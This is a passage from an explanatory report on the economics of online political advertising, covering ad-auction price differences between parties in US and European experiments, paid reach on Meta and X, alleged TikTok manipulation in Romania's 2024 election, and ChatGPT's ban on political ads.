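The threshold is easy to meet for clicks, because 50 clicks at $0.40 cost $20. It is harder to meet for rarer results such as donations. If each donation costs $40 in advertising, 50 in a week cost $2,000. Over a four-week campaign, A has $2,500 a week, enough for one ad set to meet the threshold, while B has $25,000, enough for twelve. It is uncertain how much this matters, and Loomer doubts that he would have noticed any difference in performance under the lower threshold.

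### Automated campaigns

Advertisers on Meta used to choose the audience, divide the budget and decide where in Meta's apps their ads would appear. For several years Meta has been handing these choices to its own software, called Advantage+, and in 2025 it reorganised the campaign setup around these tools. *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales and App* (Meta, 2025) describes the new setup, which automates all three choices. Meta later included campaigns that collect contact details from interested people. PPC Land, a trade publication, says advertisers no longer specify inputs "the platform can infer better".

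Meta counts a campaign as fully automated only if it has one budget for the whole campaign instead of a separate budget for each ad set. At least one ad set must also use the automated audience, and none may restrict placements, as Meta's *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads* specifies. Meta's *Version 23.0* (2025) calls this "an optimal level of automation". The same update let advertisers enter age and gender as suggestions. If a candidate enters "women aged 25 to 40" as a suggestion, the system may still show her ad to men of 60.

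A shared budget can also change which voters a campaign pays to reach. Suppose a candidate has one ad set for supporters, at $0.40 per click, and one for undecided voters, at $1.00. With separate budgets of $5,000, she gets 12,500 clicks from supporters and 5,000 from undecided voters. If she pools the $10,000 and asks for as many clicks as possible, the system will probably spend most of it on supporters because their clicks cost less, which might not be what she wanted.

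It is not entirely clear how much political campaigns use these tools. The full setup is meant for sales, apps and leads, so it suits a campaign that is raising donations or collecting email addresses better than one that only wants views. Individual features have spread further. Loomer found in *Special Ad Categories and Algorithmic Targeting* that Meta had switched on its automated audience by default for special ad categories, which include political ads, while its help pages still listed a related feature as unavailable for them.

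In 2026 Meta automated more of the process of making ads. Hale (2026), in *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*, reported in June that advertisers would only need to supply context and guidance. The launch included tools for writing ad text and new ways of testing ads, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*. By October, advertisers could generate several versions of one video with different lengths, audio, captions or end scenes, according to MediaPost's *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools* (2026). A council candidate without a video editor can now produce dozens of variants, which narrows one gap between small and large campaigns, but she still has to pay for the impressions that show which variant works.

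She also carries the risk of the software's mistakes, because under terms that took effect on 30 October 2026, advertisers are solely responsible for changes that Meta's AI makes to their ads (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*). A bad edit might leave a candidate answering for a promise she never made. She also needs to know what the software has changed, because political advertisers must flag digitally altered media.

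## Why parties pay different prices for the same voters

In the invented auction between candidates A and B, B had to pay more for the same voter because the platform expected that voter to care less about his ad. If such predictions depend on voters' politics, candidates pay more to reach people who disagree with them than people who already agree. Ali and colleagues tested this on Facebook in 2019. They registered as political advertisers, spent about $13,700 and compared ads for Bernie Sanders, then seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, with ads for President Donald Trump. A few figures differ between the first version of their results, released that year, and the 2021 revision.

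The ads in each comparison ran from one account, at the same time, with the same budget and audience, so they differed only in their content and the page they linked to. Most were copies of ads that the two campaigns had run. The researchers picked Sanders and Trump because each had spent more on Facebook than any other major candidate in his party, so a small amount of extra advertising was least likely to affect their chances.

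### Who saw the Sanders and Trump ads

Facebook tells advertisers the age, gender and location of the people who saw an ad, but not their politics, so the researchers used party registrations in North Carolina's voter records to infer party from location. They split the state's media markets into two groups and uploaded a list with only Democrats from the first group, which included Charlotte, and only Republicans from the second, which included Raleigh. Anyone in Charlotte who saw an ad aimed at this list was therefore almost certainly a Democrat. Another list reversed the pairing, so that differences between the two groups would cancel out.

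These ads were optimized for clicks. Democrats made up 69% of the people who saw the Sanders ad, 39% of those who saw the Trump ad, and 47% of those who saw a neutral ad that encouraged people to vote.

This result is not very surprising, because Facebook looks for likely clickers when a campaign asks for clicks. The researchers chose the reach objective instead for all their other tests except one with lists of political donors. They also used Facebook's own labels to aim the ads at users it considered likely to engage with liberal or conservative political content. The liberal group was the aligned audience for Sanders, meaning the users Facebook assumed shared his politics, and the conservative group was the aligned audience for Trump.

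In all nine versions of this test, run in eight places in the United States, the Sanders ad was shown to a more liberal group than the Trump ad. In one comparison, liberals made up more than 60% of the people who saw ads from Democratic campaigns and 25% of those who saw Republican ones. The difference was smaller in audiences of more than 10,000 daily users. Ali and colleagues suspect that a large audience contains enough people from the other political side who suit the ad, while a small one has too few.

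The donor test, which again asked for clicks, found no statistically significant skew. The researchers uploaded lists of about 41,000 Trump donors and 32,000 Sanders donors, expecting donors to produce an even stronger split, but the Sanders, Trump and neutral ads all went to similar mixes of the two groups. The researchers guess that Facebook knew too little about these people to judge which ad would interest them. The test used only six ads, compared with twelve in the voter-record test, but a gap of 30 percentage points would have been hard to miss. The skew therefore seems to depend on what the platform has inferred about each user, so a campaign cannot be sure whether it will appear in a given audience.

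### A page that only Facebook's crawler saw

Facebook could deliver ads along political lines simply because users react to them differently. If conservatives ignore or hide a Sanders ad, Facebook might learn this within hours and stop showing it to them. To rule out this explanation, Ali and colleagues made ads that looked identical to users but not to Facebook. Each showed an American flag, asked people to register to vote and linked to an obscure web address.

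When an advertiser submits an ad, Facebook's software visits the page the ad links to. The researchers' server recognised these visits by their internet addresses and returned a copy of either the Trump or the Sanders campaign site. Anyone else who followed the link landed on a government page about voter registration, so users had no reason to react differently to the ads.

Both delivery and price still depended on whether the ad's politics matched the audience's. In the 2019 version of the results, the ad with the hidden Sanders page cost 1.5 times as much among conservatives as the one with the hidden Trump page. Among liberals, the Trump version cost 1.2 times as much as the Sanders version. The 2021 version gives 1.4 in both directions. The 2019 figures compare what each ad cost to reach as many people as the more expensive ad reached, while the 2021 figures compare the cost of reaching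 the first 1,000 people. The audiences were also small, about 3,000 liberals and 3,600 conservatives, and the ads ran for two days. The test therefore supports only a rough estimate that the mismatched ad cost between 1.2 and 1.5 times as much.

Facebook's judgement of an ad's content affects the price before any users have reacted to it. Users' reactions may add to this effect. In a longer test, ads with a larger share of positive reactions cost less, with a correlation of −0.91, but that figure is based on only a handful of ads.

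### The cost of reaching the other side's supporters

The longer test ran for seven days in Michigan and Wisconsin, with audiences of roughly 34,000 liberals and 38,000 conservatives. The researchers budgeted $100 a day for each combination of ad and audience. They told Facebook to show an ad to the same person at most once a week, so it had to keep finding new people instead of returning to the ones it rated most suitable.

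On the first day, the Sanders ad reached 4,772 conservatives and the Trump ad reached 7,588. The cost per thousand impressions (CPM) among conservatives was $10.98 for the Trump ad, $12.65 for the neutral ad, and $15.39 for the Sanders ad. By the end of the week, the Sanders ad had reached 17,964 conservatives, 18% fewer than the 21,792 who saw the Trump ad. The pattern reversed among liberals, where reaching a thousand people cost $21 for Sanders and more than $40 for Trump.

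Each additional thousand people also cost more to reach than the last, presumably because Facebook starts with the cheapest people to reach. Showing the Sanders ad to the first thousand liberals cost about $5. After it had reached 10,000 of them, another thousand cost about $15. For conservatives, the price rose from about $10 to about $37.

Ali and colleagues compared what the two candidates had to pay to reach the same number of people in the same audience. The candidate on the other side paid between 2 and 3.5 times as much in the 2021 version, and up to 4 times as much in the earlier one. This gap is much larger than the 18% difference in people reached because each additional person costs more than the last, so a small difference in reach can mean a large difference in cost.

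Several other explanations don't fit the results. The two ads were not just driving up each other's price, because the skew was similar when the researchers ran some ads separately. A second advertising account also produced similar results. Users shared ads from the opposing candidate more often than neutral ads (0.34% against 0.03% among conservatives), so free circulation does not explain why the neutral ads were cheaper. The skew appeared at budgets from $10 to $100, which are ordinary amounts. An earlier study of Facebook's archive found that 82% of political ads cost less than $100.

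The penalty applies to both parties, so it doesn't automatically favour either. Suppose a candidate pays $10 to reach 1,000 users who lean toward her party and $20 to reach 1,000 who don't, in a district with 70,000 Republican-leaning users and 30,000 Democratic-leaning ones. To reach everyone once, the Republican pays $700 + $600 = $1,300, and the Democrat pays $300 + $1,400 = $1,700, or 31% more. In an evenly divided district, they would pay the same. The candidate who starts with fewer supporters, and so most needs to win people over, pays more.

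A real campaign would struggle to notice this because Facebook's reports don't break down the ad's audience by political leaning. A candidate who targets a whole district may reasonably assume that she is reaching a cross-section of it.

The study covers two famous politicians on one platform in 2019. The researchers bought the ads themselves instead of running them from the candidates' accounts, and they make no claim about what established campaigns pay. Meta has since rebuilt much of its ad system. The obvious next step was to repeat the test with real parties.

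### Identical ads from real parties

The Greens (GroenLinks), Labour (PvdA) and the centre-right VVD took part in such a test before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2022. *The Cost of Reach* (Votta, Dobber and colleagues, 2025) describes how they ran 135 ads from their official Facebook and Instagram accounts, with five ads per party for each of nine audiences. The ads had the same text, pictures, daily budgets, settings and timing, so only the sender and the audience could explain any difference in price.

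One party paid 9.24% to 10.74% less than the others per thousand users. An earlier conference abstract, *Investigating the Meta ad delivery algorithm with Dutch political parties*, put the difference at 7.5% to 10%. A party that pays 10% less per user reaches about 11% more people with the same money.

Before the test, the researchers publicly registered their prediction that parties would pay less to reach audiences that suited them. Prices only sometimes matched this prediction, whereas in the American results the discount always followed the candidate's politics.

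Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues, in *United in Diversity, Divided by Algorithms*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale before the European Parliament election of June 2024. Thirty parties in eight countries ran 630 ads for seven days from 29 April, with a budget of €1 a day for each ad. Three were European parties that advertised in five countries each. In each country where it advertised, a party ran five versions of a message encouraging people to vote, and aimed each version separately at people interested in politics, people without a university education, and everyone, for a total of 15 ads.

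The price of reaching a thousand people differed by an average of 4% between parties in the same country. The largest gap was in Flanders, where the socialist party Vooruit paid 27% more than another party for the same ad. Gaps tended to be widest for ads with no targeting, when Facebook has the most freedom to choose who sees them.

Prices differed far more between countries than between parties. They differed by 56% on average between any two countries, and by 332% between Denmark and Hungary. In the study's statistical model, the spread of prices between countries was about nine times the spread between parties within a country, and the spread between the three audiences was nearly three times that between parties. National parties do not compete across borders, so a Danish party loses nothing to a Hungarian one by paying more. A 4% gap between rivals in the same country is real but modest.

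### Why the two kinds of test disagree

The tests that found a penalty of 2 to 3.5 times in the United States and an average gap of 4% in Europe measured different things. In the United States, Ali and colleagues used ads for or against particular politicians and measured the price of reaching people on one side of politics. The European parties all ran the same neutral message to mixed audiences. Facebook could tell those ads apart only by the party's name, and a surcharge for one group of voters could cancel out a discount for another.

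This cancelling can be strong. If the invented district had several parties and the same prices of $10 and $20, a party supported by 40% of users would pay $1,600 to reach all 100,000 people, and one supported by 10% would pay $1,900. The smaller party would pay only 19% more in total, even though each party pays twice as much to reach a voter who doesn't support it.

The tiny budgets probably reduced the price differences further. An ad with €7 to spend in a whole country can reach only the few thousand people who are cheapest to reach, and in the American test prices rose as a campaign moved beyond that group. A party that spends €500,000 also has to reach many people who cost more. No test has yet measured what rival parties pay for identical ads at that scale.

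Votta and colleagues also looked for what the parties that paid lower prices had in common. Parties that had spent more on their accounts in the past tended to pay higher prices, which Votta calls a possible "success tax" in the conference abstract of *United in Diversity, Divided by Algorithms*. If it exists, it slightly favours poorer parties. However, the researchers could not assign spending histories at random. Parties that have spent a lot are also larger, older and better known, and with only 30 parties it is difficult to separate the effects of these traits. The results also hint that right-leaning parties and European party accounts pay less. Parties also tended to pay less when the people their ads reached matched their voters, but the effect was small and not always statistically significant.

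### Which voters cost more

Both European tests found that the price depends on the voter as well as on the party. Women, people with less education and those aged 18 to 24 cost more to reach in the Netherlands. Young adults were again more expensive in 2024, although the difference varied between parties. Prices for men and women followed no consistent pattern across countries.

Competition from other advertisers is a likely cause. A shop that sells clothes to young women bids in the same auctions as a party, and if many such shops want the same people, the party has to pay more to reach them or not reach them at all. This affects which voters hear from parties even if the platform makes no political judgement. Suppose a campaign has €1,000 and asks for as many people as possible, and that young adults cost €8 per thousand and older ones €5. It would reach the most people, 200,000, by showing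 its ads only to older ones. The ad delivery algorithm is likely to do roughly that, even if the party never asked for an older audience.

Young voters and voters with less education cost every party more to reach. This can leave competition between parties fairly equal while these voters see less of every campaign. The higher prices matter more to a party that draws much of its support from these groups.

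### What German parties got for a euro

Experiments with identical ads are well controlled but small. Ad libraries, which record real campaigns, show much larger price differences. *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram* (Bär, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) covers 81,549 ads that six parties and their candidates ran in the three months before the German federal election of September 2021. The average ad by the far-right AfD got 203 impressions per euro, or about €5 per thousand impressions, while the average Green ad got 36, or about €28 per thousand.

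The gap depends partly on how one takes the average. The figures of 203 and 36 count an ad that cost €50 as heavily as one that cost €5,000. Dividing each party's total impressions by its total spending gives a different ranking:

| Party | Ads | Spending | Average per ad | Impressions per euro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDP (liberal) | 10,327 | €1.37 million | €133 | 233 |
| Left | 2,257 | €0.39 million | €173 | 192 |
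| AfD (far right) | 2,487 | €0.58 million | €232 | 151 |
| CDU/CSU (centre right) | 15,349 | €2.34 million | €152 | 128 |
| SPD (centre left) | 12,525 | €1.53 million | €122 | 111 |
| Greens | 38,604 | €3.61 million | €93 | 57 |

The AfD is now third, behind the liberals and the Left, and its lead over the Greens shrinks from more than fivefold to less than threefold.

Even the smaller gap does not measure bias. Bär and colleagues used the midpoint of each range Meta reports for spending and impressions, which can badly distort the figures for small ads. Suppose an ad cost €10 and got 1,200 impressions, or 120 per euro. If its ranges were €0 to €99 and 1,000 to 1,999 impressions, the data would record about €50 and 1,500 impressions, or 30 per euro. If the ad had cost €90, the data would overstate its impressions per euro instead. The Greens ran nearly half of all the ads, with the lowest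 average cost, so their figure is the most prone to this error.

The parties also ran different kinds of campaigns. Ads got fewer impressions per euro when they excluded many kinds of people or ran alongside more competing political ads. Each extra week online was associated with 25 more impressions per euro. The ad library doesn't show whether a party asked Meta for clicks or for reach. A party that pays for clicks will usually get fewer impressions per euro, because it is competing for the people most likely to click. Green voters also have above-average incomes, which may make them more expensive to reach.

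Some of the gap may come from the ad delivery system that Ali and colleagues examined. Bär and colleagues suggest that the AfD's inflammatory topics attract attention, which would lower the price of its ads in the auction. The raw figures don't separate this effect from the others.

### Why a prediction model did not settle it

To separate these influences, Bär and colleagues first ran a statistical analysis of the ads' characteristics, such as their tone, timing and platform. The AfD still got more impressions per euro than every other party, including 149 more than the Greens and 21 more than the FDP. However, this analysis did not include targeting choices and age groups, which the researchers analysed in separate models, so the AfD's lead could still come from choosing a cheaper audience.

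The researchers then trained a machine-learning model to predict each ad's impressions per euro from everything they knew about it. They treated any gap between the predicted and actual figures as a sign of possible favouritism. FDP ads got 13 more impressions per euro than predicted, or 10% of the average ad's figure, and AfD ads got 3 more, or 2%. Ads from the Greens, the SPD and the CDU/CSU got fewer than predicted.

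These leftovers cannot measure bias, because the model was given the party that published each ad. If Meta secretly gave one party a 30% discount on every impression, the model would learn to predict lower prices for that party, and the leftover would be close to zero despite the discount. A larger leftover, like the FDP's, shows only that the model did not fully learn the pattern in that party's prices.

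Removing the party's name from the model would not isolate any favouritism, because the unexplained variation would also include every other difference between the parties that is missing from the data, such as the campaign objective. The full model explained only 40% of the variation in impressions per euro, so a great deal is missing. Bär and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that Meta's published data are not enough for outsiders to check its prices.

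Stefan Feuerriegel, one of the researchers, says in LMU's *How the Meta algorithm influences election advertising* that competition suffers if some parties consistently pay more than others "for similar ads". The German records cannot show whether the ads were similar enough to compare. The Dutch and European tests could show this, and their price gaps were far smaller.

### Men, women and populist parties

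Ad records also contain the age and gender of the people who saw each ad, so researchers can study delivery as well as price. In *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) studied more than 110,000 ads from 25 EU countries in the three months before the 2024 European election. They kept only ads that did not target men or women specifically. Men still accounted for 54.1% of all views.

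The researchers subtracted the percentage of women in each ad's audience from the percentage of men. This difference was 6.2 percentage points higher for ads by populist parties than for comparable ads by other parties. The paper's abstract describes this as a male share that is 6 points higher, but the share of men is only 3.1 points higher. For example, if an ordinary ad reaches 53.5% men and 46.5% women, a difference of 7 points, a comparable populist ad would reach 56.6% men and 43.4% women, a difference of 13.2 points.

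The difference was 7.0 points higher for far-right parties than for centrist ones, and 7.4 points lower for far-left parties, whose ads reached relatively more women. In Sweden, 71% of the people who saw far-right ads were men, and 56% of those who saw far-left ads were women. In Estonia, however, populist ads reached more women than men.

The estimate for populist parties ranges from about 4.6 to 8.5 points, depending on the method. In one of the paper's own checks, which measured the share of men directly, the far-right estimate halved to 3.5 points, as it should, but the populist estimate stayed at 6.2. The populist estimates before and after this check can hardly both be right.

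Bär and colleagues suggest a feedback loop as a possible cause, but make no causal claim. If men respond more to the first showings of a far-right ad, the system shows it to more men, and their responses strengthen the pattern. This fits the American experiments, but the parties' own targeting is a simpler possible explanation. The researchers knew which ages and genders a party had targeted but not which interests or places, and their data would also lack any uploaded lists of supporters. Populist parties in Europe tend to have more male voters. A party that aims its ads at its existing supporters, or at people interested in hunting, will reach mostly men even if the algorithm doesn't favor them.

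The earlier German study has the same weakness. It found that the AfD reached about 13% more men than it had targeted, while the Greens reached 5% more women. But 72% of the ads used targeting criteria beyond age, gender and location, which can also change the balance of men and women.

### Is a discount for relevant ads fair?

Meta defends these differences by arguing that relevant ads are better for users. Facebook told advertisers that it subsidised relevant ads in a help page that explained the auction in general and did not cover elections.

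The argument has some force in politics too. Many Sanders supporters would rather not see Trump's ads, and may hide them or use the app less if they see too many. More contact with the other side does not necessarily help either. Ali and colleagues cite research by Christopher Bail and others which found that messages from opposing politicians can make people more partisan. A candidate asking for donations usually wants to reach supporters anyway, so the discount helps her.

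Votta and colleagues reply with the example of two companies, one selling cat toys and the other dog toys. The companies do not really compete, so showing each ad to the right pet owners helps everyone. Parties compete for the same voters, so a system that makes some of these voters cheaper to reach for one party than for another affects the contest between them.

The platform judges an ad's relevance by estimating how a person will respond to it, which is a poor guide to what a voter would find useful. An undecided voter might learn more from a candidate whose ads she has never clicked on. Relevance is also a weaker justification for discounts in the European tests, where the ads were identical. Users saw the same request to vote whichever party had paid for it, so a price gap can only reflect who sent the ad or how the auction works.

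### Price gaps compared with budget gaps

A price difference can reduce or increase a richer party's lead. Suppose one party has ten times the budget of another and both spend it all at constant prices. The table shows the richer party's lead in people reached for the price gaps found in the experiments.

| Price gap | Richer party pays more | Richer party pays less |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | 10 times |
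| 4% (average, 2024 test) | 9.6 times | 10.4 times |
| 12% (largest estimate, Dutch test) | 8.9 times | 11.2 times |
| 27% (largest, 2024 test) | 7.9 times | 12.7 times |
| 2 to 1 (opposing supporters, US test) | 5 times | 20 times |
| 3.5 to 1 (opposing supporters, US test) | 2.9 times | 35 times |

The Dutch figure is 12% because a party that pays 10.74% less leaves its rival paying 12% more.

When budgets are this unequal, spending affects how many impressions a party gets much more than the price gaps in the European tests do. In Germany, the Greens spent 9 times as much as the Left and 6 times as much as the AfD. They paid more per impression but still got 2.7 times as many impressions as the Left and 2.4 times as many as the AfD.

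The FDP spent 38% as much as the Greens but got 55% more impressions, either because of the auction or because of what it chose to buy. Price matters more when budgets are close. In the 2026 US midterms, the Republican side spent about 8% more than the Democratic side nationally. An 8% price gap, well within the range of the European tests, would cancel that lead. Laws that cap spending also make price matter more, because when every campaign has the same budget, the one that pays less per voter reaches more people.

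## Paying for reach outside the ad auction

Spending caps and equal prices in the ad auction matter less if campaigns can turn money into views in other ways. A campaign or its supporters can promote an ordinary post, pay a monthly fee that may increase the reach of everything they publish, or hire people who already have an audience. The results often look like ordinary posts, and voters and regulators find it harder to see who paid.

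### Boosted posts

Boosting a post means paying the platform to show it to more people. In *Explaining paid amplification*, Rijo (2026) describes how a boosted post still competes with every other ad in the auction and carries a "sponsored" label, but usually keeps the likes and comments it collected for free. The council candidate can therefore publish ten videos, see which one people respond to, and pay to boost the bus-fare video once it has 300 likes.

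In May 2012, Facebook began letting Pages with more than 400 likes pay to boost their posts, with budgets starting at $5. According to Facebook, an ordinary Page post then reached about 16% of the Page's fans. The advertising group Ogilvy later studied 106 brand Pages and found that average reach fell from 12.05% in October 2013 to 6.15% in February 2014. The figures are old and cover companies, but they help explain why Page owners started to pay.

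Buying ads might also increase the reach of an account's unpaid posts in ways other than gaining it followers. Meta's feed uses comments as a ranking signal, so comments on a boosted post may help its unpaid ranking, though it is unclear whether Meta treats comments from paid impressions differently. On TikTok, a promoted video keeps the likes and comments it gains during promotion, but campaigns cannot openly use this because TikTok does not accept political ads.

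There is little evidence either way on whether paid political ads also gain unpaid reach. *An Analysis of United States Online Political Advertising Transparency* (2019) cites an earlier study in which political video ads uploaded to YouTube also drew unpaid views, which made them more effective. In the Facebook tests with Sanders and Trump, however, users rarely shared the ads. Platforms also have a commercial reason not to give away reach that they can sell.

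Neither result shows whether boosting posts affects the reach of an account's other posts, because both concern only the ads themselves. Researchers could test this by boosting posts on a random half of a few hundred similar Pages and comparing the reach of unboosted posts in the two groups. No published experiment appears to have done this.

Boosts are the easiest of these payments to trace. Boosted posts carry a "sponsored" label, and on Meta, political ones must name their funder and are listed in the ad library. Where the law caps campaign spending, a boost counts toward the cap like any other ad the campaign buys. The library does not count the unpaid views the post got before and after the boost.

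### Subscriptions that raise ranking

On Twitter, a blue checkmark used to mean that the company had confirmed an account as authentic and notable. On X, anyone can buy one with a Premium subscription. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that the code Twitter released in March 2023 gave subscribers an advantage in the feed by multiplying their posts' scores by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. Posts usually reached strangers only if someone in the viewer's network had liked the post or followed its author, but code from the same year exempted subscribers' posts.

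These multipliers are large compared with the usual differences between posts' scores. In the earlier example with the 2023 weights, the candidate's explanation of bus fares scored 0.205 and her rival's slogan 0.167. If only the rival subscribes, his slogan scores 0.334 among people who don't follow him and 0.668 among people who do. To match that higher score, the explanation would need a 4.4% chance of a reply instead of 1%.

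In the code that X released in September 2025, the multipliers are either missing or in parts that no longer run. Bekavac and Mayer found that the model that predicts how users will respond to a post still uses its author's verification status. That status could raise or lower the post's score, but outsiders cannot tell which because X has not released the model. X's push notifications still come from an older service that puts subscribers' posts first by default.

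X published a rewritten system in January 2026. In a file that accompanies the code, X lists the steps that produce a post's score in the May 2026 version, and none of them is a multiplier for subscribers. X (2026) also reports that it removed "every single hand-engineered feature". But the system still fetches the author's verification status. A model that learns from users' past behaviour could also keep favouring subscribers without any explicit rule, if years of extra visibility have won them more followers and replies.

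### Does the subscription work?

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) is the one measurement that covers political accounts. It used data from an earlier study that captured the ranked and chronological Twitter feeds of 806 Americans at the same moments in February 2023. There was no statistically significant difference in how much visibility the ranking gave accounts that paid for verification and unverified accounts (p = 0.39). Accounts that still had the old, free checkmark, such as businesses and government officials, lost visibility.

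This is hard to reconcile with multipliers of 2 and 4 because the data come from about a month before Twitter published the code, and Twitter may have been using different settings in February. The ranking model may also have given subscribers' posts low scores, so that the boost only raised them to the level of other posts. The sample was small, and a result that is not significant does not prove that the effect was zero. The study also cannot show whether the old checkmark itself reduced officials' visibility, since they may have posted things that drew fewer replies.

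Newer figures point the other way. Buffer's *Does X Premium Really Boost Your Reach?* (2025) analysed 18.8 million posts from 71,000 accounts between August 2024 and August 2025. Buffer, which sells tools for managing social media accounts, found that subscribers' posts had about ten times the median reach of other accounts' posts:

| Subscription | Monthly price | Typical impressions per post |
|---|---|---|
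| None | $0 | under 100 |
| Basic | $3 | slightly more than with none |
| Premium | $8 | about 600 |
| Premium+ | $40 | over 1,550 |

People who pay $40 a month for X are likely to have more followers and to put more work into their posts. Buffer argues that follower numbers alone cannot explain the gap, but it does not compare accounts of similar size, and its data covers all kinds of accounts, not politicians' in particular.

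Even if the subscription caused only a small part of this gap, it would be far cheaper per impression than ads. Suppose a candidate on Premium+ posts ten times a day for 30 days. If the subscription caused the whole difference of 1,450 impressions per post, she would gain 435,000 impressions for $40. At a CPM of $8, $40 buys 5,000 impressions in an ad auction. If the subscription caused only a tenth of the difference, she would still gain 43,500 impressions, nearly nine times as many as from the ads.

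The subscription may matter most in replies. When X introduced its top tier in 2023, it promised subscribers the "largest boost for your replies" (Fortune, 2023). A campaign's supporters could use this to put their comments near the top of the replies to an opponent's post.

X shows users the checkmark but does not tell them that a post may rank higher because its author pays. According to BEUC, the European consumer organisation, X treats these posts as organic, so they do not appear in its ad library. BEUC argued in July 2026 that boosted posts from subscribers can count as promotional content and should then carry an ad disclosure. Bekavac and Mayer regard this as an open legal question. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over the checkmark's misleading design, but that decision did not concern ranking.

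Like X, Meta sells visibility this way. Its paid verification promises "prioritization and greater visibility in some areas", according to *Verified scams* (2026), an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es. It is unknown how much visibility a politician gains from paid verification.

Spending limits work poorly here because they don't measure how much reach the money buys. A campaign can report its $40 subscription as an expense and stay far below any cap. If 1,000 supporters each buy an $8 subscription and repost the candidate's messages, they spend $8,000 a month that probably never appears in the campaign's accounts.

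### Influencers, gifts and fake accounts

A campaign can also pay people who already have an audience. The platform may receive no money for an influencer's video, so it ranks the video like any other organic post, and viewers may take it for a personal opinion unless the influencer discloses the payment. Hired or automated accounts can also like, share and comment on a post so that the ranking system treats bought activity as public interest. The allegations about Romania's 2024 presidential election include all of these methods.

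The campaign for the first round of Romania's presidential election ran from 25 October to 24 November 2024. Călin Georgescu, an independent far-right candidate who had trailed far behind in the polls, came first with about 23% of the vote. He had declared zero campaign spending.

*The Great Data Standoff* (2025), a study of researchers' access to platform data, divides the preliminary evidence about TikTok into three tactics:

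- A coordinated network of accounts produced fake engagement and triggered TikTok's search recommendations.
- At least one campaign paid small influencers, without disclosure, to promote an ideal candidate whom they did not name.
- People used TikTok's livestream gifts to promote political content. Viewers buy virtual coins, send them to a streamer as gifts, and the streamer can turn the gifts into money.

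*Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) recounts that, according to Romanian intelligence documents, 25,000 TikTok bot accounts that supported Georgescu suddenly became active a few weeks before the vote. On 6 December 2024, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, citing possible interference by a foreign state. Georgescu asked the European Court of Human Rights to suspend the annulment as a temporary measure. It refused, but did not rule on whether the annulment was justified. The European Commission opened a formal investigation into TikTok. The Romanian authorities barred Georgescu from standing in the new election in May 2025, which Nicușor Dan won.

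The most detailed account of the money came almost two years after the vote. In October 2026, prosecutors sent the businessman Bogdan Peșchir, known on TikTok as "bogpr", to trial, accusing him of 874 acts of voter bribery, according to *Bogdan Peșchir, finanțatorul campaniei pe TikTok a lui Călin Georgescu* (Ilie, 2026). Their earlier request for his arrest alleged that he had put large sums into promoting Georgescu on the platform. The amount is uncertain because *Stenograme* (Buciu, 2026) gives one million euros in its headline and "millions" in its summary.

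The case file also contains transcripts of messages. In those reported in Mediafax's *„Le-am dat șah-mat la TikTok. Punem președinte nou* (2026), Peșchir offers the campaign money and ways to push pro-Georgescu livestreams to the top of TikTok's rankings. Pricop's *Stenograme din dosarul finanțatorului campaniei pe TikTok a lui Călin Georgescu* (2026) reports that Peșchir made the first approach, through a volunteer who had helped collect signatures for Georgescu. Georgescu and his campaign coordinator then learned of Peșchir's involvement. A message to Peșchir from the candidate's account reads: "I'm deleting the conversation. I advise you to do the same."

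These messages matter for spending limits because they bear on what the candidate knew. If a supporter spends his own money without the candidate's knowledge, it is hard to hold the candidate to a cap. If the candidate knew and agreed, the case for counting the money as campaign spending is much stronger, and a declaration of zero would be false. The transcripts suggest that the campaign knew about Peșchir, but they don't prove that Georgescu wrote the message himself or approved any particular payment.

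The bribery charge raises the separate question of whether Peșchir paid people in return for political support. He denies it and says he attached no conditions about the recipients' politics to his donations, according to Buciu (2026) in *Mecanismul de influențare a alegătorilor pus la cale de „Regele TikTok-ului”*. The question is hard to resolve because viewers send livestream gifts every day simply because they enjoy the show. A streamer who praised a candidate and then received a large gift may have understood what it was for without anyone saying so.

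The file complicates the question of who paid for what. According to Buciu, somebody diverted a campaign meant for Nicolae Ciucă, the candidate of the centre-right National Liberal Party, and adapted it to support Georgescu. This may be the influencer campaign for an unnamed ideal candidate. If so, money meant for one candidate helped make another visible, and viewers had no way to know about the money or its diversion.

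As of early December 2026, the payments and their purpose were still allegations that had not been tested in court. The evidence also does not show how many extra views the money bought. Bots can inflate likes, but their effect on reach depends on how TikTok's ranking responded and how much of the activity the company filtered out.

EU disclosure law has changed since then. Under the TTPA, which has applied since October 2025, a political message that someone pays an influencer to publish counts as political advertising, and voters must be able to see who sponsored it. The rule works only if somebody admits to the payment, and it would probably have done little about gifts that the sender describes as donations.

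### Ads inside AI assistants

People also ask AI assistants about politics, and some of these now carry ads. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. They appear below the answers, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI says ChatGPT advertisements remain limited to the US*, and OpenAI says the ad system does not affect what the chatbot writes. The headline is out of date because OpenAI announced in May that it would extend the ad pilot to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

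Campaigns cannot buy these ads. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026, 20 November version) excludes ads for or against candidates, parties, referendums and public policy. It also bars all ads from conversations that involve political campaigning or persuasion, so a shop's ad should not appear below a request to draft a campaign leaflet.

The ban also covers nonpartisan ads. Advertisers may not encourage people to vote, and government bodies may not advertise at all, even with public service announcements. An electoral commission therefore cannot use ChatGPT ads to remind people of a registration deadline. OpenAI checks most ads with automated systems, so some political ads may still run. The company says it currently excludes political ads and expects its list of permitted categories to grow.

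As long as ChatGPT's ban on political ads holds, there is no political ad spending there for spending limits to cap. Other companies may choose differently. Microsoft put ads into its Copilot assistant in 2023, and Google began testing them in AI Mode, its conversational search tool, in 2025. Google matters more for elections because it already sells political ads in many countries outside the EU and would only need to allow them in AI Mode.

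## How feeds rank unpaid political posts

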